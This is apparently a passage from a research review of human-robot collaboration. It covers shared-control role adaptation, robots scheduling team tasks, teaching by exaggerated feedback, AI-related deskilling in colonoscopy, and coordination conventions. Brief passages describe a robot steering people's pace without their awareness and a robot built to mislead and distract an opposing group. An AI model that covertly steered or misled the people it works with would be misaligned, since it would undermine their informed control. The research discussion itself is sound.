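People mostly didn't notice the gradual changes in the continuous scheme, although the experimenters had described the schemes to them beforehand. The researchers suggest that the robot's strong pull made people feel they had to hurry, which might explain the shorter times. If so, the robot steered their pace without most of them being aware of it. Mörtl and colleagues also warn that people who go along with such a robot seldom take the initiative, so they would learn little. For training they recommend the stepped scheme,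 whose changes people can notice, but they did not measure what anyone had learned. More than a decade later, Vianello, Ivaldi and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of role transitions and adaptation in human–cobot collaboration*, still found little research on how people perceive and react to a robot that changes its role.

### When a pause counts as consent

A hard push can mean "let's go" or "let me lead". The continuous scheme treats it as "let's go", so the robot takes over more of the work when someone pushes hard in the expected direction. *Continuous role adaptation for human-robot shared control* (Li, Tee and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a sign that the person wants to lead, which the robot infers from the force it measures. If the person keeps pushing hard, the robot follows. If the person applies no force, the robot leads and finishes the task by itself. In between, the two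 share control, and the robot keeps updating the balance.

A simple rule, not the paper's own formula, illustrates this. Suppose the robot's share of control moves 20% of the remaining way to a target each second. The target is 100% when the person applies no force and falls steadily to 0% at 40 N. If the robot starts in full control and the person pushes with 40 N, the robot's share is 80% after one second, 33% after five and 11% after ten. A brief bump changes little, but a steady push gives the person the lead. If the person then stops pushing for five seconds, the robot's share climbs back to 71%.

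Li, Tee and colleagues derive their rule from game theory and show that it gives optimal control for a coordination game between two players. In their experiments, it performed better overall than fixed roles, in both error and effort. But the proof depends on the assumption about what a person's force means. A person may stop pushing to look behind them, change their grip or think about whether the table will fit through a gap. Under this rule, the robot then starts to take over, just when the person is least sure that the table should move.

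A longer pause doesn't necessarily make consent more likely. Suppose people who want to follow apply little force 80% of the time, people who want to lead do so 20% of the time, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. After one second of little force, the chance that the person wants to follow is 80%. If the robot treats three such seconds as independent evidence, it becomes 98% sure. But the person may have paused once to look over their shoulder, in which case the chance is still about 80%.

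*Human Robot Cooperative Object Manipulation with Contact Changes* takes the opposite approach. Its robot defers to the person while their intentions are unclear and leads once it understands them. This avoids moving a load that the person wants to keep still, but if the person is waiting for the robot, neither moves, though a robot that can speak could ask what the person wants.

*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) tries to predict when a person will want to take over. It estimates this from the person's "stubbornness", which changes as the robot leads further along a path.

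The researchers asked 20 people how likely they were to choose each of several openings, then showed them videos of a robot gradually leading towards each one. They tested the robot's performance only in simulation. People carrying a real object might take over at different points than people watching a video, because pulling against a moving load takes effort.

### What people say they want

People may want to make the decisions without doing the heavy work. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a person and a robot shared a physical task, with one controlling position and the other controlling force. Participants rated the robot's usefulness on a scale from −2 to 2.

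| Who controlled position | Who controlled force | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Robot | 1.04 |
| Robot | Robot | 0.66 |
| Person | Person | 0.18 |
| Robot | Person | −0.01 |

The difference between the top two rows was not significant, so people were fairly content to let the robot do everything. They least liked having the robot choose the position while they supplied the force. Satisfaction was also lowest in that arrangement, at −0.62, compared with 0.94 when the roles were reversed.

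Several studies from 2026 found that people liked robots that took the initiative, even when this took more time or effort. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a seven-layer coloured tower from memory, working alone, with a robot that helped on request, or with one that brought bricks and pointed out errors unasked. Working with a robot took longer, but 67% of people preferred the robot that acted unasked and 78% thought it the most useful. In the table-moving study, by contrast, the fastest scheme was not clearly the favourite. Both results are reasons to report time and preference separately.

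*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a robot that adapted the division of work to the person with an even split of seven activities each. With the adaptive robot, people could state preferences such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". They took on more of the work, averaging 8.7 activities. All but two still preferred the adaptive robot, and they mentioned a greater sense of control and a more predictable robot.

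Control also depends on whether people can tell what the robot intends. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), a robot shared control with a person and conveyed its intent through a guidance field, which made its influence on the movement easy to recognise. People and the robot disagreed less with the guidance field than without it, and 10 of 12 participants preferred it to the two alternatives.

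A robot that always follows may not be the best partner either. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a soft robot followed a person's lead in moving an object, and people rated human partners higher on nearly every measure. But on several measures the robot did about as well as human followers in an earlier study, so part of the gap may come from the follower role rather than the robot, though comparing ratings across studies can't confirm this.

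*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that estimates whether a person wants to lead or follow and adapts to them, but takes the lead back if they perform poorly. Forty-eight people each did three pick-and-place tasks with it. The paper reports that the robot improved team performance and that people viewed both it and the collaboration positively. In an earlier study by the same group, a strategy that balanced the person's preferences against the robot's plan also improved performance without making people think worse of the collaboration. A person's preference therefore counts only as long as following it does little harm to the team's performance. The designers decide how much harm to allow, and a person who performs badly because they are tired may need a different response from one who is still learning.

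People may also choose differently from what they say they prefer. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues describe a study of household robots in which people wanted less autonomy for critical tasks, such as booking a doctor's appointment. But when the robot carried biscuits from the kitchen, they leaned towards the autonomous version, contrary to their stated preference. In *Dancing with REEM-C* (2024), a humanoid robot led people in a dance, partly through touch. Those who had been most positive beforehand about being close to robots disliked the parts with touch signals the most. A questionnaire given before the task is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

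Whether the human or the robot should lead also depends on how much the team's score penalizes errors compared with delays. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite a warehouse study in which people picked orders faster when they led the robot and more accurately when they followed it.

### Finding the leader in a team

With more than two people, a robot first has to work out who is following whom. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for this in *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*, which Li, Kwon and Sadigh extended in a later paper with the same title. They used a game in which several players must agree, without talking, on which of several fixed targets to capture together.

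The robot builds a leader-follower graph. Each player has a link to every target and every other player, and the number on each link is the probability that the player is following that target or player. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate these probabilities from how players move. They told pairs of people whom or what to follow, recorded 186 games, and added simulated games to the data. The network scores one pair at a time, so the robot can combine the scores for a team of any size. The robot then keeps the most probable link for each player, or the next most probable if the first would have players following one another in a circle.

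The estimates were much better than chance but often wrong. A network trained on simulated games with three players picked the right leader 63% of the time in games between three people, compared with 29% for random guesses. In simulated games with five players, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 19% for random guesses. A network trained on simulated pairs was right only 47% of the time with three people. Stanford AI Lab notes in a blog post that training on larger groups helps but requires collecting more data. If errors for different players were independent, 63% accuracy would mean the robot had all three links right only about a quarter of the time.

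The robot may not need to redirect every player. Suppose Ana is heading for the left target with Ben and Cleo following her, while Dev is heading for the right target, which is better, with Eva following him. The robot looks for the player with the most followers among those going the wrong way, which is Ana. If it redirects Ana, and Ben and Cleo keep following her, three people change course. If it mistakes Ben for the leader and redirects him, only he changes course.

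For each move it could make, the robot predicts what the graph would look like a few steps later, then picks the move that gives the highest probability that Ana is heading for the right target. The prediction assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed, so only the robot's movement differs between the options. The robot therefore models how its move would change the estimated roles, but not how Ana would react. HERB, in contrast, planned with an estimate of how likely the person was to switch.

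Li, Kwon and Sadigh report that, in simulation, robots using the graph influenced groups more successfully than robots without it. Sagheb and colleagues classify the method as one for short-term influence, so a team that met such a robot every day might learn to ignore it, as drivers did.

Real teams may also have no leader. *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024) observed people working at a table, with one handling cubes and another a bowl. In seven of ten pairs, the person with the cubes led throughout, mainly because their job was slower and set the pace. In groups of three, the pattern was weaker or absent. One participant said there was no leader but that they "kind of follow" a partner who had put her cube in first. In the training games, the researchers had assigned every player someone or something to follow, so the network had no training examples of a person who followed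 no one and nothing.

The robot can also use the same graph to distract a group. It tries to become the leader of the group's most influential member while lowering the probability that this member reaches the shared target. Li, Kwon and Sadigh suggest this for opposing teams, such as enemy drones. The robot uses the same model of the group but maximises a different quantity.

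## A robot that assigns the work: awareness and skill

When a person and a robot move a table together, they divide the effort as they go. On an assembly team, someone assigns the tasks beforehand. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested having a robot assign them. The robot's plans saved time, and most people were happy to let it plan. In a later study, the group found that people knew less about what their team was doing when the robot planned.

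### Who assigns the tasks

A participant, a human assistant played by an experimenter, and a PR2 robot worked as a team to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. For each kit, one member fetched and checked the parts, and then one of the two people built it, because the robot could fetch kits but not build them. Only one member at a time could use each fetching or building station, and the team had to finish a kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. These limits make the best plan hard to find. The robot used a scheduling program called Tercio, which divides the tasks among the team, puts them in order, and then tries a different division. It ran 25 times and kept the best result.

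Each of the 24 participants worked under three arrangements, and the researchers varied the order. In one, the participant assigned every task on paper. In another, they chose only their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything. In all three arrangements, the robot decided the order of the tasks. The table shows the average times.

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
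|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Person and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The robot saved 347 seconds compared with the person, 285 from faster planning and 62 from assembly, which was 11% faster. If a team repeats the same job ten times with one plan, the faster planning saves about 29 seconds per job and the better plan saves 62. Participants planned the whole team's work only once, so they might have planned faster with practice. Practice did speed up assembly, which took 66 seconds less in the third trial than in the first, about as much as the robot's plans saved.

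These participants fit the definition of a suboptimal partner, because a better division of the work was available to them. The robot took over the planning instead of changing how they planned, much as the delegate in the bargaining game made its user's moves. The team's time improved, but there was no evidence that the person had become a better planner.

### Why people gave up control

Participants said they would be more willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks than if they shared the decision or decided alone (p < 0.001 for both), although the researchers had expected people to prefer some say over their own tasks. One said that comparing times for three workers was "a headache". Another objected that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some wanted the robot to plan but let people override it, an option the experiment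 did not test.

A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who pretended to plan on paper while an experimenter ran Tercio. People felt that this co-leader understood and appreciated them more than the robot did. When people chose their own tasks, they took on about 12% more work than Tercio assigned them with the robot, and 11% less with the human co-leader. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, and that this bias may be stronger with a robot.

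The participants' preference for the robot's plans is limited evidence. They were students and young professionals whose jobs were not at risk, and each worked for a single 90-minute session. Nobody told them how long their teams had taken, so they based their preference on their impression of how well the work had gone.

Such impressions can be wrong. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, used the same kind of Lego task to study which assignments people liked. They varied whether the robot gave participants their preferred type of task and whether it kept them busy, and each of these improved participants' ratings of the team. Participants who were busy with tasks they liked agreed more strongly that the team had finished as quickly as possible, although all the schedules took about the same time.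 A robot could therefore seem to people to improve the team's performance just by giving them more of the work they enjoy.

### Testing what people know

The psychologist Mica Endsley described three levels of situational awareness: perceiving what is happening in a task, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. She also developed a test of this awareness, in which an experimenter stops a flight simulation, blanks the displays and asks the pilot to recall the state of the simulation.

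The 2017 study adapted this test for the assembly team. Twenty students each worked under one of the three arrangements. They had three minutes to study the finished schedule and then started work. After about 200 seconds, the experimenter stopped them and asked what each team member was doing, had already done and would do next. The students did not know the test was coming, so they had no reason to memorise the schedule.

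For each team member, the score counts the tasks the participant named wrongly and the tasks they left out.

| Team member | Correct answer | Participant's answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Fetch B, build C1 | Fetch B, build A | 2 |
| Assistant | Fetch C1, build A | Fetch C1, build D, build G | 3 |
| Robot | Nothing | Fetch E | 1 |

The team's score is 6, and a perfect score is 0. Someone who credits a task to the wrong team member makes two errors, because they add it to one list and leave it off another.

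These are the average numbers of errors in the experiment.

| Question about the team | Person assigned tasks | Person and robot | Robot assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is everyone doing now? | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| What has everyone done so far? | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

People made significantly more errors about current tasks when the robot assigned everything than when they shared the decision with it. They made significantly more errors about past tasks when the robot assigned everything than when they did so themselves. They were also less confident in their knowledge when the robot was in charge. The shared arrangement was the best for knowing what was happening now but almost as bad as full robot control for remembering what had happened, a result that is hard to interpret with only about seven people in each group.

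People may also remember a plan better if they made it. Those who assigned the tasks had spent several minutes thinking about the schedule before the three-minute review, while the others saw a finished one. This is still a drawback of letting the robot plan, but showing the current plan on a screen might remove much of it. The problem would be harder to fix if people had instead stopped paying attention to their teammates.

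The experiment ended with the questionnaire, so nobody had to take over from the robot. The question closest to testing this asked who would do the remaining tasks if the robot were no longer available, but the paper does not report how accurately people answered it. The results therefore show what people had forgotten, but not how much that would have slowed them down if they had taken over.

### Taking over when the machine fails

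Earlier research on automation did measure this. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps with decisions. When the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. Those who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who monitor a machine can watch information without working out what it means for the current situation, as they would if they had to choose a route themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. People may also trust the machine and so pay less attention, get less feedback, or lose skills they no longer practise.

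Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, ran an experiment with 30 people and several automation failures. People recovered less well when the machine had been carrying out the task for them. The Lego workers might do better after a failure, because they gave up the planning but kept fetching and building. However, they would have to take over the planning, and someone who can still build a kit may not know which kit to build next.

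Whether the robot should plan therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose it fails in a share f of jobs, and each time the person's poor awareness adds d seconds to the recovery. Letting the robot plan is faster on average if f × d is less than the time it saves. If it saves 347 seconds and fails in one job in ten, it is still faster on average unless each failure adds more than 58 minutes. In a repeated job where only the 62 seconds of faster assembly count, the limit is about ten minutes. A confused worker might also be injured or let a faulty part through. Gombolay and colleagues recommend that people keep the main authority if they are likely to have to step in, or if stepping in badly would have serious consequences.

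Flathmann and colleagues found that people had a greater mental workload with highly influential AI teammates, which suggests that giving up influence may not free people's attention. Someone who has to keep adjusting to an agent's choices may be busier and less aware of the overall task. But the later cooking-game studies mostly asked players about trust, workload and satisfaction. Researchers could test whether a steering agent keeps its partner informed or leaves them reacting to one move at a time by stopping a game to ask players which ingredients are in each pot and what the agent is about to do.

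### Modelling how a person learns

A robot that plans for the team can improve the team's score even if the person learns nothing, but a robot could also use its influence to teach. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people controlling a robot arm by hand gestures. Someone new to the arm may not know that it lags or drifts to one side, and they learn this by watching how it responds to their commands. The robot can change what they learn by changing how it responds.

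The method uses θ to represent the person's internal model, which is their current belief about how the arm moves. In other settings, θ can stand for their goal or preferences. After each movement, a learning rule updates θ from what the person just did and saw. Because θ can't be observed directly, the researchers recorded 12 people using an unfamiliar arm without help. They assumed each command was roughly the best one given the person's belief at that moment, and trained a neural network to find the learning rule that made the recorded commands most probable. To make the calculation feasible, they approximated the arm's movement with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic one.

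The robot then plans with θ as part of the situation, much as HERB planned with adaptability. For teaching, its reward at each step is

reward = −(distance between the person's belief and the truth)² − (change the robot makes to the person's command)²

The first term rewards the robot for correcting the person's belief, and the second for leaving their commands alone. In most of the simulations, the robot stopped intervening once the person's belief was close enough to the truth.

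Tian and colleagues contrast this with methods that model only how a person reacts. With those methods, the person may learn nothing even after many interactions. In another simulation, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but only the robot knew which tray had room. A robot that knew people could learn pushed harder towards that tray at first and had to help less later. A robot that assumed people never change kept disagreeing with the person, then gave in and followed their commands. The first robot's early effort is like the rounds that a leading robot gives up in the two-strategy task.

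### Better practice can mean worse learning

A simple example shows why a teacher might make practice harder. Suppose a robot arm drifts 3 cm to the left on every movement. The person starts by expecting no drift, and on each movement aims to the right by the amount of drift they expect. After each movement, they revise their estimate 20% of the way towards the drift they just saw. The table compares three ways the robot could behave during three practice movements.

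| During practice, the robot | Drift the person sees | Average miss in practice | Drift they expect afterwards | First miss without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3 cm | 2.4 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Corrects the drift | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 3 cm |
| Doubles the drift | 6 cm | 4.9 cm | 2.9 cm | 0.1 cm |

The robot that corrects the drift produces perfect practice but the worst result afterwards, because the person never sees the error they need to learn about. The robot that doubles the drift makes practice worse but improves the later result, and the person learns as much in three movements as they would in 17 without it.

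The teaching robot has to know how fast the person learns. If each movement closes 40% of the gap between the drift they expect and the drift they see, three doubled movements leave them expecting a drift of 4.7 cm, and they overcorrect by 1.7 cm. Without the exaggeration, they would have missed by only about 0.6 cm. The robot also has to stop exaggerating in time, because otherwise even a slow learner will eventually expect a drift of 6 cm.

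In motor learning research, constant physical guidance can raise people's scores during practice but lower them in later tests without help. The usual explanation is that people come to rely on the guidance and don't learn to detect and correct their own errors. A robot that always pulls a table the right way, or an agent that always blocks the worse ingredient, could have the same effect.

In Tian and colleagues' user study, the teaching robot exaggerated the arm's bias at first. Ten people moved the arm between four points on a table, using a finger in front of a webcam. Each practised with two simulated versions of the arm, each drifting along a different axis. The robot taught them about one version and left them to learn the other alone. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones for the real arm when the robot taught them (p = 0.001).

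This measure is better than the arm's accuracy because it uses the person's own commands, not the combined result of the person and the robot. In the example above, it would correctly favour the robot that doubles the drift, even during practice. But a person who sees the arm drifting badly may push harder against it straight away without learning anything lasting. People practised each version for only three runs of about a minute, and there was only weak evidence (p = 0.098) that the robot's advantage changed between the first and second half of practice. The study shows that a robot can change people's commands during practice, but it did not include a later test without the robot, which would show whether they learned more.

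### What happened to doctors' unaided detection

The best-known recent evidence on how people perform without AI after a period of using it comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

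In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres began using AI routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 of these examinations before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and was still lower after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

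The study is observational, so it can't establish that using AI caused the fall. The patients examined without AI may have differed before and after doctors started using it. If doctors found adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 16% of low-risk ones, a drop in the share of high-risk patients from 52% to 27% could produce the whole fall with no loss of skill. That would be a large change in three months, but a smaller one could account for part of the fall. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time, and it found no other direct study of doctors' skills after they had used AI.

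An aid can still help overall if the gain when it is on outweighs the loss when it is off. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it, a gain of 12.5 points. If this gain and the Polish loss both applied at one hospital, AI would raise total detection only if doctors used it in more than about a third of examinations. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies examined different patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that some studies of routine practice have cast doubt on the gain with AI.

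A detection aid marks spots on a screen. Unlike a steering agent, it has no model of the doctor's habits and no plan to change them. A steering agent that moved people to a better strategy could improve their skills. The colonoscopy result is a reason to test what people do without the machine, but it doesn't predict whether a steering agent would make them more or less capable.

### A test with the agent removed

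In the missing experiment, researchers would first measure how each person plays alone, then randomly assign people to practise with a steering agent, with an agent that only adapts, or without help. They would test everyone unaided immediately after practice and again after a delay of, say, a week. All groups should practise for the same time, because people improve with practice anyway, as they may between the first and last 100 steps of a cooking game.

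In the two-strategy task, where people start with A and B is better, the possible results would mean different things.

| With the steering agent | Straight after removal | A week later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | The person has learned to prefer B |
| B | B | A | The change was temporary |
| B | A | A | The person was only going along with the agent |
| A | A | A | The steering failed |

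Someone who knows that B is better may still do A if they doubt that a new partner will follow, so researchers could tell participants that the test partner will match whichever strategy they choose. The partner would have to behave the same way with everyone and never lead, or it would start teaching them again. In a cooking game, researchers could instead give each person a kitchen they can run alone and count the ingredients they choose. They could reveal the bonus only to a separate group, to test whether one sentence of explanation works as well as an hour of steering.

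The experiment would also need more people than most of the studies described so far. If 60% of the steered group and 30% of the adapting agent's group chose B a week later, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 60% and 40%, the study would need about 95 per group for the same chance.

For the assembly team, researchers could switch off the scheduling robot halfway through a job and time how long the participant takes to make a workable new plan. Some participants should have planned with the robot for weeks and others for only one session, because poor awareness could slow people down on the first day, while lost planning skill would take longer to appear.

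## Habits learned with one partner that fail with others

A person can keep everything they learned with an agent and still do badly with the next partner, because some habits work only with a partner who shares them. A person and an agent who adapt to each other can form such a habit without either making a mistake.

When two people meet in a narrow corridor, keeping left and keeping right work equally well if both do the same. In this example, 70% of people keep left and 30% keep right. A person practises with a robot until the two always pass smoothly.

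| Convention the pair learned | Score with each other | Chance of matching a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 70% |
| Right | 1.0 | 30% |

Joint performance is perfect in both rows, so it can't reveal which habit will fail elsewhere.

How much this matters depends on how long people stay with a new partner. If each person in a mismatched pair switches with probability one half after each failure, the pair fails twice on average before matching. Someone who learned "right" then loses an average of 1.4 rounds per new partner, and someone who learned "left" loses 0.6. Over 20 rounds together, those losses are only 7% and 3% of the rounds. If partners meet once, as drivers usually do, the failure rates are 70% and 30%.

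Chance often decides which convention a pair learns. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of agents that had to agree which of two words stood for which of two objects. The speaker chose its first word at random. If the listener guessed correctly, both agents took this as evidence of what the word meant to the other, and they quickly settled on that meaning.

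Agents trained together in the cooking game also form habits that other partners can't follow. In *NestRL*, such agents succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other training runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same dish, so their habits involved more than the choice of dish.

### What the task requires and what is only habit

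In basketball, everyone has to dribble, but only some teammates agree that pointing down means a bounce pass. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that learns the skills a task requires separately from the conventions it shares with a partner, so it doesn't have to relearn the whole task with each new partner.

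In the main example, a game, two players each choose one of several options without talking and score if they choose the same paying option. If only one option pays, any sensible partner will choose it, but if two pay equally, the pair needs a convention for choosing between them.

The agent's neural network has one task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate partner module for each partner. Each module gives a probability for every action. For each action, the agent multiplies the two probabilities, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. In the corridor, the task module might give 70% to left and 30% to right, and the module for a colleague who keeps right might give 10% to left and 90% to right. The products are 0.07 and 0.27, so the agent keeps right 79% of the time with this colleague.

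Left to itself, training could divide the knowledge between the modules in any way. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

penalty = sum over actions of |task module's probability − the agent's average probability across its partners|

The task module learns to give high probability to an action the agent takes with every partner, and to spread probability over the workable options when the choice depends on the partner. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and trains a new partner module, so it experiments mainly where partners differ. When the task changes but the partner stays the same, it keeps the partner module and retrains the task module.

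Shih and colleagues tested this on the matching game, on a block-placing puzzle in which only one player sees the target, and on a small version of the card game Hanabi. The agent with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners. These partners were all programs, although the researchers built some from recorded human choices.

They also had 23 pairs of people play the matching game and then try a new version with the same partner. On their first attempt at the new version, pairs did much better when the same two options were rewarded as before than when a different two were. People therefore carry a habit over to a new task with the same partner, much as some of those who had seen HERB give way with the table expected it to give way in the hallway. Nobody changed partners, so the study doesn't show what happens with a new partner.

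### Training agents not to form private habits

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) aims to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. In its example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they match. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point each time. Two agents that trained separately match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. Both would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can tell apart from the rest.

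Their method, Other-Play, leads agents to this choice by scrambling the labels. The agent trains with a copy of itself whose version of the game has different labels, changed at random in ways that don't affect the rules or payoffs. It learns the policy π that maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the pair's expected score. If the agent always picks lever 3, its relabelled copy may pick any of the nine equivalent levers, so the pair earns 0.11. No other lever pays 0.9, so relabelling never moves that one, and the pair earns 0.9.

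Hu and colleagues then applied Other-Play to full Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The highest possible score is 25. In this game, Other-Play scrambles the colours of the cards. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each card was playable.

| How the agents trained | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
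|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Extra task and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Ordinary agents did badly with unfamiliar partners because they interpreted the same hint differently. For example, one used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong ordinary agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the ordinary one. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004). Hu and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it compares only one agent of each kind. The Other-Play agent still scored about six points less with people than with other agents trained the same way.

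Other-Play also ignores useful conventions that people already share. Left and right have the same payoff in the corridor, so the method treats them as interchangeable, and its agent matches people half the time. An agent that knew the population would keep left and match people 70% of the time. On a road where everyone drives on the left, the Other-Play agent would still match people half the time, while the informed agent would always match them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often coordinate through shared associations, as when friends who lose each other in New York think of the same meeting place, but their method assumes that no such associations exist.

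Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that Other-Play can still produce several equally good policies that don't work together. For example, two players who choose between two identical levers may happen to match on the first try. They can keep matching if both stay or both swap, and relabelling the levers doesn't favour either plan. An agent that stays will fail with one that swaps. In Hanabi, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling the colours doesn't change this private code. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that it solves the formal problem, but they conclude that the formal problem misses the original aim of avoiding such arbitrary rules.

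### What people carry over to a new partner

Hawkins and colleagues tested how conventions spread within 23 groups of four people. One player used a chat box to describe an abstract figure so that the other could pick it out. Each person played 16 rounds with one member of the group, then 16 with each of the other two. Players could see when their partner changed.

The researchers tested whether people carry every habit over to a new partner, start afresh, or do something in between, and the results fit the last. Descriptions got shorter as a pair played, then longer again when the partner changed, so people did not assume that a newcomer knew their shorthand. But their first description for each new partner was shorter than their first for the previous one. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

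This caution should limit the harm from a habit learned with one agent, but it may protect less against many copies of the same agent. Suppose someone has no idea which side people keep to in the corridor and thinks every split of the population is equally likely. After one partner who always keeps right, they should expect the next to do so with probability 2/3, and after three such partners, 4/5. But if the three were robots running the same program, they provide almost no evidence about other people, and the real figure is still 30%.

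The groups in this study were also small and closed. By the last 16 rounds, each person's new partner had already played with both of that person's earlier partners, so shorthand could spread through the group. Pairing people with an outsider would have been a harder test. Some of the shortening may have come from practice, although practice alone wouldn't explain why different groups settled on different descriptions. Someone unsure of a new partner could write a longer description, an option that a person choosing a side in a corridor doesn't have.

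People and language models may have trouble forming conventions with each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game in which partners stayed together for 50 rounds. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% correct, and pairs of GPT-5 models from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. Instructing the model to write short, humanlike descriptions helped, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than pairs of people. The model's near-perfect score with a copy of itself was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with a person. The study used GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting in October 2025, so newer models may do better.

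A limited search found no study from 2024 to 2026 in which people practised with a steering agent and then played with new people or different agents. *NestRL* comes close because its agent usually led simulated partners by committing to a recipe first, and when it did, they adopted its choice 84% of the time. In a study with 25 people, teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with this agent and 52.0% with PACE, a strong comparison agent. But the study measured only success with the agents, not how people played with a human partner afterwards.

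That experiment could be small. After practice, each participant would play with someone who had never played with the agent, and the researchers would record whether the two matched on the first try. If the true match rates were 30% in one group and 70% in the other, about 24 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Steering people towards a common convention

An agent could also lead people away from a rare convention. Someone in the corridor who switches from right to left raises their chance of matching a stranger from 30% to 70%, and the people they meet benefit too.

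| Share of people who keep right | Chance that two random people match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |

If robots persuaded a third of those who keep right to keep left, the chance that two people keep to the same side would rise from 58% to 68%. If they taught one in seven of those who keep left to keep right, it would fall to 52%. Robots that picked a side at random for each person would push the population towards an even split, the worst case, even though every person would score perfectly with their robot during practice.

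The choice is harder when the less common convention is also the better one. In the two-strategy task, matching on A earns 3 and matching on B earns 4. If 30% of other people do B, a person who sticks to B averages 1.2 a round with strangers, while one who does A averages 2.1. B is better with strangers only if more than 3/7 of them, about 43%, do it. For a person who uses the same strategy with everyone, learning B is worthwhile only if the robot is their partner in more than 47% of rounds. People who can keep separate habits for different partners, as Hawkins and colleagues found they partly do, could use B with the robot and A with others.

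Current steering methods mostly focus on the pair alone. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains an agent with some simulated partners who know one convention and others who can follow several. The agent learns to test what its partner can do, then lead them to the convention with the highest reward for the pair. If two conventions give the same reward, the agent has no incentive to choose the one that strangers use. A bonus for keeping the partner's strategy stable, as in the volleyball example, doesn't provide that incentive either.

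Sriraman and colleagues also weight every convention equally in training, because agents may discover some conventions much more often than people use them. Equal weighting is reasonable without data about people, but in the corridor it would mean assuming an even split when the real split is 70 to 30.

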